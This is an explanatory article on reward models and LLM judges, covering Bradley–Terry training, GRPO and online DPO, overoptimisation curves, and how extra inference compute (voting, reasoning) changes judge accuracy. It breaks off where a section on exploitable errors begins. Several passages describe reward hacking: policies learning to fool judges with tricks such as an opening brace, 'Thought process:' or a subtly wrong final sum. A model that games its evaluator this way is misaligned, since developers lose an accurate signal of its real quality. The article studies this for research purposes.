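# Inference-time scaling for reward models and its effect on reward exploitation

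## Reward models, training against them, and the question of extra compute

A reward model is a learned program that reads a prompt and a language model's response, then scores the response. Developers use these scores to train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and each round of training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored well. Many newer reward models are themselves language models, which can spend more computation on a score by reasoning at length before giving a verdict or by giving several verdicts for a program to combine. The extra computation tends to make scores more accurate on fixed test sets, but its effect on training is harder to establish. Training reinforces high-scoring responses even when the high score is a mistake, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether a stronger reward model leaves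 fewer such mistakes for the policy to find or introduces new ones.

### Scores for work that no program can check

A program can check some tasks automatically, for example by comparing the last number of a maths solution with a reference answer or running a test suite on a piece of code, though these checks can miss errors such as a bug that no test covers. There is no comparable check for a short story or a piece of advice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls these non-verifiable domains, and training in them has to rely on somebody's preferences. People are too slow to judge every response during training. Even in a small experiment, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a policy for 300 steps with 256 responses per step, so a single run produced 76,800 responses to score. Developers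 therefore collect a limited number of comparisons once and train a reward model on them to predict people's preferences for other responses.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe. For each prompt $x$, a person or another model marks the better of two responses. The reward model gives each response $y$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the recipe assumes that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability

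$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%.

A reward model of this kind outputs only a number. A judge is a language model that serves as a reward model and writes its verdict as text, such as a grade from 0 to 9 or the letter of the better response.

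### One step of training

In each training step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The next step starts from the updated policy.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and gives a response with reward $r_i$ the advantage $(r_i-\bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a judge can only accept or reject, and it accepts one response of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each of the seven gets about 0.35. A lone accepted answer to a hard prompt therefore has seven times the weight in the update of an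 accepted answer to an easy one, even if the judge accepted it by mistake.

Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs only a ranking. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a version for creative writing in which the policy writes two stories per prompt and the judge compares them twice, once in each order, to offset any preference for whichever comes first. If the two verdicts cancel, the trainer discards the pair. Otherwise, the update raises the probability of the preferred story relative to the other, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. "Online" means each round uses fresh pairs from the current policy, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset.

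In best-of-n selection, the policy generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. This changes no weights, but it is a convenient substitute for training because a larger $n$ optimizes the output more strongly for the reward model's score.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far any of these methods has moved a policy from its starting point. They sample responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and average the results. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n, it is given by $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 148 responses gives a KL divergence of about 4 nats. The standard training objective, as set out in *Reward Hacking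 in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. This penalty is optional. Liu and colleagues left it out because they saw no benefit from it, and Lyu and colleagues also trained without it.

### The curves of 2022

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means earning reward through the evaluator's mistakes rather than better work. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward (the score the policy trains on) still rises while true quality falls. A run can contain exploitation without overoptimisation, for example when the policy cheats on some prompts but improves on enough others to keep average quality from falling.

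Detecting overoptimisation requires knowing true quality throughout a run, which would normally take fresh human labels at every checkpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels as proxies. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded how the large model scored the results. The model that stands in for the truth is now usually called the gold judge, whatever form its judgments take. Liu and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues both use the same arrangement.

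The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the path, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. $R$ is the average gold score, in standard deviations, with the initial policy at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs how fast quality climbs early on, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation eats into the gain. Both are fitted numbers that depend on the proxy's size and training data. (The second formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails very close to the start, as Gao and colleagues point out.)

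Invented coefficients are enough to show the shape. With $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=0.8$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.2$:

| Responses to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here. Choosing among 22,000 responses gives about the same quality as choosing among six, even though the proxy score rises throughout. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, so its fit beyond $n=1{,}000$ was a prediction.

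Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to errors that appear when the policy's outputs leave the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise alone would not make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, but the gold score would still rise, by half a point for each point of proxy score if the variances were equal.

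Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparison data gave better gold scores. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the height of the peak grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This quantity rises only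 from 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy.

Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate an evaluator, which their own models were too weak to do.

### A good test score and a good teacher

Testers usually grade a reward model by its static accuracy. They assemble prompts, each with one response known to be better than the rest, and count how often the reward model gives that response the top score. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most with four responses, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

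Researchers disagree about how well a reward model's static accuracy predicts the result of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents a benchmark whose scores have a 77% correlation with performance after training, which leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found only weak correlations for earlier benchmarks in mathematics. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores track best-of-n results closely, but that a top-ranked reward model can do badly in reinforcement learning if it descends from a different base model than the policy. This makes sense because reinforcement learning moves away from the starting policy, while best-of-n stays near it.

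Part of the gap is unrelated to exploitation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly in training when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes, however accurate the ranking. How much a reward model's scores vary can differ from one policy to another.

Which responses a reward model misjudges also matters. Two reward models may each fail on 5% of a test set, one on responses the policy never writes and the other on a phrase it writes constantly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that errors on initially improbable outputs barely affect training. It also proves that scoring a mediocre output too low can help, by keeping the policy from settling there. The first guarantee shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error the policy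 can't reach in a short run may become reachable in a long one. Lyu and colleagues found that the more accurate of two related verifiers (judges that compare an answer with a reference) was open to exploitation more often. In runs on hard problems, the verifier with static accuracy of 0.979 was exploitable in all three runs, and the one with 0.933 in one of three.

A test set is fixed and usually contains text by people or by other models, while the policy's own text changes with every update. Raychev and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy on pairs of human stories from Reddit, but during training the same judges compared pairs of stories newly written by the policy. Because training favours whatever scores well, it shifts the policy towards responses that the judge overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*,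 compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. A judge that is right on 98 of 100 test items can be wrong on most of the policy's responses after a thousand updates, if the policy has learned to write mostly responses like the two it misjudged.

### Extra compute for the judge

Inference-time scaling of a judge means spending more computation on each judgement while the judge's weights stay fixed. The judge can reason at greater length before its verdict, or it can judge the same response several times and have a program average the results or take a vote. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses repeated judging. Liu and colleagues speak of scaling up the "supervision compute".

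A larger judge also uses more computation per verdict, but it has different weights and different knowledge. Gao and colleagues varied the size of their reward models, all of which gave a single score without reasoning. More training also changes the judge's weights. A policy that reasons longer or writes many drafts uses the extra computation to produce the work being judged. The term "inference-time scaling" can be confusing because many researchers, including Malik and colleagues, use it for best-of-n, where the extra samples come from the policy.

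Real experiments tend to change several of these things at once. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, but used ordinary supervised training for their answer-only judges, which give a verdict with no written reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on the gold judge's own chains of thought, which the answer-only judges never saw. Comparing two such judges therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their training also differs. Varying the number of votes or the length of reasoning for a single judge makes a cleaner comparison, but it takes a lot of compute because the judge has to grade every response in the run. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for the reasoning judge and another 32 for the policy, for about 120 hours. Raychev and colleagues found that voting over 5 or 16 judgements improved static accuracy modestly,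 and then trained their policies with one judgement per ordering.

### Four meanings of "more likely to be exploited"

The claim that a stronger judge is more, or less, open to exploitation can refer to four quantities, and they need not move together.

The most direct measure is frequency. Lyu and colleagues count the share of a policy's outputs that match a known cheating pattern, fail a hidden rule-based checker and still pass the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measures the share of *wrong* answers that the judge accepts, which rose from 27% to 86% for one small policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge. Because the first measure is a share of all outputs and the second a share of wrong answers only, a policy that gets nearly everything right can score low on the first and high on the second.

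Exploitation that occurs equally often can reduce quality a little or a lot. When Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against that 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 69% to 90%, while real accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. A smaller policy trained against a 1-billion-parameter judge reached 100% acceptance, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The first run also missed a possible improvement, because the same policy gained about five points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. Kim and colleagues measure the loss in best-of-n as the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve.

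Some exploits are easier to detect than others. Some of those that Lyu and colleagues studied consist of just an opening brace or the words "Thought process:", and their simple rules caught all 6,123 labelled examples without flagging any of 12,500 genuine solutions. Wang shows a subtler kind, a solution to a word problem in which every step is right until the last line, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. If extra compute eliminated the first kind but not the second, exploitation would become rarer but harder to notice.

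Transfer means that an output that fools the training judge also fools evaluators not used in training. In mathematics, a rule-based checker can still compare outputs with the right answer, but in creative writing the reference is another learned model. The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody has established how well it judges a policy's writing after long training. A trick that works on both judges raises the gold score, as Liu and colleagues found with their own gold judge. Any estimate based on the gold score of how often exploitation occurs or how much it lowers quality will then be too low.

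## How a reward model spends extra compute

A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, gains nothing from judging the same response more than once, because it runs a fixed calculation and returns the same score each time. Repeated runs can help a judge that writes text, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the likely ones, so its judgments can vary. A setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature zero, or greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so every run gives the same judgment.

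*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models into three designs. Scalar models output a number. Semi-scalar models write a critique of the response, and a numerical output layer computes a score from the critique. Generative models write only text, and a program extracts the scores from it. The paper introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model.

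A semi-scalar model writes a new critique each time, but its scores can still vary little. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one, called CLoud, from the same 27-billion-parameter base model as DeepSeek-GRM (Google's Gemma 2). Averaging eight of CLoud's scores raised its overall benchmark result from 68.5 to 68.8, while DeepSeek-GRM's rose from 67.9 to 70.6 with the same number of samples. CLoud's critiques varied a great deal, but its output layer turned them into nearly the same number each time.

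### Separate scores or a comparison

A pointwise judge scores each response separately. A pairwise judge reads two responses and picks the better one, so it can't rate a single response, and it needs some kind of tournament to rank more than two.

A program can add up repeated pointwise scores, which keeps the information about how much better one response seemed. Pairwise verdicts on their own allow only a majority vote, in which a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a pairwise judge from Gemma 2, and eight votes raised its result by only 0.6 points. Weighting each vote by the probability the judge gave its verdict increased the gain to 1.1 points.

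A pairwise judge's verdict can also depend on which response comes first. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same data and tested them on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively more correct. The 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge changed its verdict on 28% of the pairs when the responses swapped places. The pointwise version read one response at a time, so order could not matter, but it gave both responses the same score on 8% of the pairs. If a pairwise verdict counts as correct only when it is right in both orders, and a tie counts as an error, the pairwise judge was right on 42% of the pairs and the pointwise judge on 58%. At 70 billion parameters, both reached 60%.

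DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise in a looser sense, because it reads all the responses to a prompt together and then scores each one. The order of the responses can therefore affect their scores. The program that runs the model shuffles the responses before each judgement so that any order effects average out across judgements.

### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

DeepSeek-GRM first writes its own criteria for the prompt, which the paper calls principles. It then critiques each response against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience explained through analogies. The model gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the text was. It scored the responses 8 and 9, ranking them in the same order as the label. A scalar model trained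 on compatible data ranked them the other way round.

The judge writes the principles because a preliminary experiment suggested that good ones matter and that untrained models are unreliable at writing them. On a set of hard chat prompts, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with its own, and 77.8 when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores. Gemma 2 scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 under the same three conditions. The filter used the correct answers, which a judge would not have for new responses, so the filtered scores only indicate how much good principles could help.

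The researchers then trained the judge in two stages to write such principles unaided. The first stage was rejective fine-tuning. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgements for each example in a collection of labelled preference data. The researchers discarded every judgement that failed to give the best response the highest score, along with examples on which all three judgements were right, since these were too easy to learn from. For some examples, they collected a further judgement with the best response named in the prompt. The critiques in these hinted judgements were sometimes cut short, especially on reasoning problems. The researchers trained the judge on the remaining 186,000 judgements and about 1.07 million examples of general instruction following.

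The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge now in the policy's place. For each of 237,000 examples, the judge writes four judgements, and a simple rule rewards each one:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the best response has the strictly highest score}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A tie for first place therefore earns −1. With only one response to judge, the score has to match the label exactly. The rule uses only the extracted scores, so a correct ranking earns the same reward whether the critique is good or poor. Training needed a fairly strong KL penalty because, with a weaker one, the judge tended to collapse on some categories of test prompt and develop biases towards others.

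The paper also reports that leaving out the principles lowered the overall score from 69.9 to 67.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 66.1 to 68.7 even for a judge that had not been trained on the first stage's filtered judgements. The general instruction data mattered more than either, since removing it lowered the first-stage judge's score from 68.8 to 63.3.

### Adding up votes and discarding bad ones

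To spend more compute on a verdict, DeepSeek-GRM writes $k$ separate judgements, each with its own principles, and a program adds up the scores. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score that judgement $j$ gives to response $i$, the final score is

$$S_i^{*}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}.$$

Summing also makes the scale finer. One judgement can give only ten different scores, while the sum of 32 judgements can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

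Suppose three judgements score two responses (7, 6), (5, 8) and (8, 5). The totals are 20 and 19, so the first response wins. A majority vote would also choose it, by two to one. But if the second judgement had been (4, 9), the totals would be 19 and 20, and the second response would win despite losing two of the three judgements.

A few poor judgements can decide a result this close. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a written judgement ranks the responses correctly. They built this scalar model on Gemma 2 as well, and trained it on judgements marked right or wrong according to the labels. It rates all $k$ judgements, and the program adds up the scores from only the highest-rated ones, normally half. In the example, if the meta model drops the second judgement, (5, 8), the totals become 15 and 11, and the lead grows from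 one point to four.

### What the votes gain

The paper's overall score is the average of four benchmarks. RewardBench has pairs of responses in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, supplies two of the four benchmarks, one based on people's votes and the other on right and wrong answers to problems in subjects such as maths and coding. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. All four measure static accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues mention using their judge in online reinforcement learning only as future work.

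| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion parameters | RewardBench | PPE, people's votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1 sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 samples | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 samples | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 samples, meta model | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
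| 32 samples, meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The headline gain of 3.1 points, from 67.9 with one sample to 71.0 with 32, somewhat overstates the benefit of voting. A single judgement scores two points lower with random sampling than with greedy decoding, so 32 votes gain only 1.1 points over one greedy judgement.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Going from 8 samples to 32 takes four times the compute and adds 0.4 points, whereas adding the meta model to 8 samples adds 1.4. The 1.4-point gain also depends on the meta model's newly trained weights, not only on inference-time compute.

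Voting helps least on PPE's problems with right and wrong answers, where 32 samples score only 0.9 points higher than one. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on the same problems rises to 91.6 when it is given the correct answer. Most of its errors there come from not having the solution, and voting doesn't remove that kind of systematic error. The scalar model the researchers trained for comparison scored 66.7 on these problems, higher than any version of DeepSeek-GRM without a reference answer, but only 57.9 on RMB.

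For pointwise judges, which see one response at a time, much of the gain from voting may come from breaking ties. The 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge of Whitehouse and colleagues was right on 65.0% of PPE's correctness pairs with a single greedy judgement and gave tied scores on another 13.7%. Averaging 32 scores raised its accuracy to 74.8%. Tossing a coin for each tie would have raised it to about 71.9%, so roughly seven of the ten points gained could have come from tie-breaking alone. The pairwise judge of the same size, which has no ties to break, went from 72.9% to 73.7% with 32 votes.

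### Voting against a larger model

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained judges from larger models and compared them with the 27-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench. With 32 votes, the small judge scored 88.5, about the same as the 88.4 from a single greedy judgement by a 671-billion-parameter model. With the meta model and eight samples, it scored 89.8. They conclude that adding compute at inference can be more worthwhile than increasing model size.

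This comparison favours the small judge because the researchers, short of resources, trained the larger models on only 50,000 filtered judgements and without reinforcement learning. The small judge also needs more arithmetic to reach the same accuracy. It makes 32 passes through 27 billion weights, while the larger model makes one pass through 671 billion and, as a mixture of experts, uses only part of them for each token. However, the small judge needs far less memory and can write its 32 judgements in parallel.

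The same experiment included DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 84.9, slightly below a 236-billion-parameter judge that had only the first stage of training. The researchers take this as a sign that long reasoning does little for general-purpose judging, but the evidence is thin. To save money, they tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 300 examples, so the margin of error is roughly four points either way. Whitehouse and colleagues obtained 90.6 for DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmark. Nearly all of the difference is in hard chat and safety, where the two results are 10 and 13 points apart, so a different prompt or answer format may explain it. DeepSeek-R1 did very well on RewardBench's reasoning category in both papers, scoring 95.6 in one and 97.4 in the other.

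### Training a judge to reason before its verdict

The other way to spend compute is to let the judge write more before each verdict. Reinforcement learning can train it to use the extra text well, because its verdicts can be checked even when the task itself has no verifiable answer. For example, if a dataset records which of two stories is better, a program can check whether the judge picked that story.

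Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1, a family of judges, on 22,000 pairs of responses that needed no human labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a model wrote one response to the prompt and another to a distorted version of it, and the second counted as worse. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. Training again used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. One variant received the reward only if it was right with the two responses shown in either order, which cut the share of verdicts that flipped on PPE's correctness pairs from 37% to 29% for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Adding rewards for correct formatting and penalties for wrong verdicts brought no clear improvement.

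The pointwise J1 learned from the same pairs, without true scores. It rated the two responses separately, from 0 to 10, and received the reward if the better response got the higher number. Both versions learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the responses against it. Their reasoning stayed short, at around 500 tokens for pairwise judges and 300 to 400 for pointwise ones. The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge scored 69.6 on PPE, up from 65.8 for the Llama model it started from.

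*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a training stage before reinforcement learning. Stronger models (OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) wrote arguments for why the better response in a labelled pair was better, and the judge trained on 8,700 of these. Reinforcement learning then gave the judge a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. RM-R1 first classifies a prompt as a chat or reasoning task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem and compares the responses with its solution. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria and explains the weights.

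In one example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a judge that had skipped the preparatory stage preferred a tidy list, although some of the symptoms on it were not typical. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, identified the doubtful symptoms and chose the other response.

The largest RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 over three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar model in the comparison. Its whole advantage came from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 to the scalar model's 70.9. The scalar model led on RewardBench, 95.1 to 90.9, and slightly on RMB. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), RM-Bench tests for two failings that RewardBench rarely exposes: missing a subtle error and favouring a polished style. A judge that works out the answer has an advantage on RM-Bench's maths and coding questions, and RM-R1 got 92% of the maths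 pairs right.

To measure how much the reasoning itself contributed, Chen, Li and colleagues trained answer-only judges from the same starting model. With the full data, the reasoning judge averaged 81.2 and the answer-only judge 77.4, but the reasoning judge had reinforcement learning and the answer-only judge had ordinary supervised training. In a smaller experiment, both judges had supervised training on about 9,000 examples. The one trained on written arguments scored 79.2, and the one trained on verdicts alone scored 76.6. However, the arguments came from much stronger models, so the judge trained on them also had more to learn from.

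In the same paper, accuracy rose as the limit on the judge's output increased from 512 to 8,192 tokens. This is evidence that longer reasoning helps, but each limit had a separately trained judge, so the weights differed too.

More recent judges use more elaborate rewards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that gives each of two responses a helpfulness score and also ranks them. The judge earns 4 points for the correct ranking and loses points as its scores move away from the labelled ones. It also loses half a point if its scores and ranking disagree, and 8 points if the program cannot read its verdict. The penalty on inaccurate scores lets the judge learn from groups in which every sampled judgement prefers the same response, which made up 78% of the total. If only the ranking counted, every judgement in such a group would earn the same reward, and GRPO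 would give each an advantage of zero.

### The same judge with reasoning on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off, which makes it possible to compare the two modes with identical weights. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this for three small models on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. They measured compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the individual arithmetic steps of a calculation. These are the results for the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters:

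| Mode | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1 |
| Reasoning off, combined judgements | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning off, seven worked examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning off, written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
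| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning added more than ten points while using less than twice the compute. Compute rose so little because the judge has to process the prompt and both responses with or without reasoning, and this accounts for much of the total. Combining several answer-only judgements tripled the compute and added less than one point.

The gain varied widely by category. Scores on hard chat and reasoning each rose by about 19 points, while ordinary chat had almost no room to improve. On safety, a written rubric beat reasoning by almost eight points, perhaps because safety judgements follow a policy that the rubric states and the judge can't infer. With reasoning on, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing between two responses.

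Reasoning also made some correct verdicts wrong. In hard chat, it corrected the verdict in 22.5% of cases and introduced an error in 4.0%. Jayarao and colleagues suggest using the fast mode for easy cases and reasoning for difficult ones, although this requires a way to tell them apart.

They then tested how easily irrelevant information swayed the 4-billion-parameter judge, using 1,000 RewardBench examples. They swapped the responses, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, or attributed one to a human expert or a well-known chatbot. In other tests they mentioned the demographic group of a response's author, inserted an irrelevant sentence or had another model pad out the worse response. The judge kept its verdict in about 91% of cases with reasoning and 85% without. Padding changed the most verdicts, with the judge keeping 83% with reasoning and 74% without. Reasoning made the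 judge less consistent in some tests, by two points in hard chat when the researchers attributed a response to a named source and by less than a point in two of the ordinary chat tests. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a judge that keeps a wrong verdict still counts as consistent.

The advantage held in a test on 23 languages, where reasoning raised the average score from 75.6 to 84.5. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) also found that reasoning helped two larger models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.6, rank responses by how well they followed instructions. Turning reasoning off lowered the correlation between the models' rankings and the correct ones by 6% to 33%. Majority voting raised the correlation by up to 28%, but the benefit levelled off at five to seven votes, and nine votes did slightly worse than seven. The highest of these correlations was only 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and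 0 means no relation.

More text before the verdict doesn't always help. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to use rubrics, which scored 56.5 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3 with a model-generated one.

### What it costs

A judgement that takes little arithmetic can still be slow, because a model can read a prompt in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. *FairJudge* (2026) presents a judge with a full mode and a fast mode, which is 12 to 13 times quicker with only a marginal loss of accuracy. Voting is easier to speed up than long reasoning, because separate judgements can run in parallel if there is enough hardware. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect eight parallel samples to add little delay, but acknowledge that generative judges are far less efficient than scalar ones, which limits their use in large training runs.

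The extra compute adds up over a training run. The small experiment by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 responses. A scalar model would score them without writing any tokens, but a pointwise judge that wrote 32 judgements of 350 tokens for each response would write about 860 million tokens.

Pairwise judging gets more expensive as groups grow. Comparing every pair among $n$ responses takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

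comparisons, and twice as many judgements if each pair appears in both orders. A GRPO group of eight needs 28 comparisons, or 56 judgements, where a pointwise judge needs eight. For a group of 64 the figures are 2,016 comparisons and 4,032 judgements. Votes multiply all of them again. A knockout tournament needs only $n-1$ comparisons, but it identifies a winner without scoring the rest, and GRPO needs a reward for every response. Online DPO with two responses per prompt avoids the problem entirely.

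DeepSeek-GRM can also avoid it by reading the whole group at once. On the parts of RMB that test picking the best of several responses, it scored about the same with the full list as with a series of pairs. The full list scored 62.3 for helpfulness and 57.0 for harmlessness, compared with 62.1 and 57.5 for pairs.

The same compute could instead go toward sampling more responses for best-of-n selection. But Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that reward models became worse at telling good answers from bad ones as the number of sampled answers grew.

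### The strongest judges of 2026

Some judges now do more than write out their reasoning. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from Alibaba that works through an evaluation procedure in steps. It opens rubrics, checklists or reference answers when the task calls for them, and it can run code to test a claim. It records evidence for each criterion before giving a verdict. The judge scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2, 91.5 on RM-Bench and 82.1 on JudgeBench. With a larger underlying model, it scored 85.2 on JudgeBench.

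A scalar model comes close to this performance without generating any text. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model that scores in a single pass, reached 84.1, 92.8 and 80.0 on the same three benchmarks. It beat Skill-RM on RM-Bench, which had been the showcase for reasoning judges in 2025. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model detects small differences in content despite distracting length and formatting, so a scalar model can evidently learn to do that too. Skill-RM's clearest remaining advantage is on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the more correct of two difficult answers.

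These high scores also depend on the test. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on picking which of four responses, in deliberately different styles, suited a particular preference. The best model chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scalar models best combined accuracy with consistency across rewordings of the same prompt, and generative judges did especially badly on writing tasks.

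These 2026 results, like the earlier ones, all measure static accuracy. When Raychev and colleagues trained creative-writing policies against judges of different sizes, most of the best results came from larger judges and answer-only judges, though one 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge remained competitive.

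## Which errors extra compute removes and which it leaves to exploit

If a judge scores the same response many times, its scores scatter around an average. Extra votes reduce the scatter, but they do nothing about an average that is itself wrong. Write the score from the $j$-th judgement of a response $y$ as

$$S_j(y)=q(y)+b(y)+\varepsilon_j(y).$$

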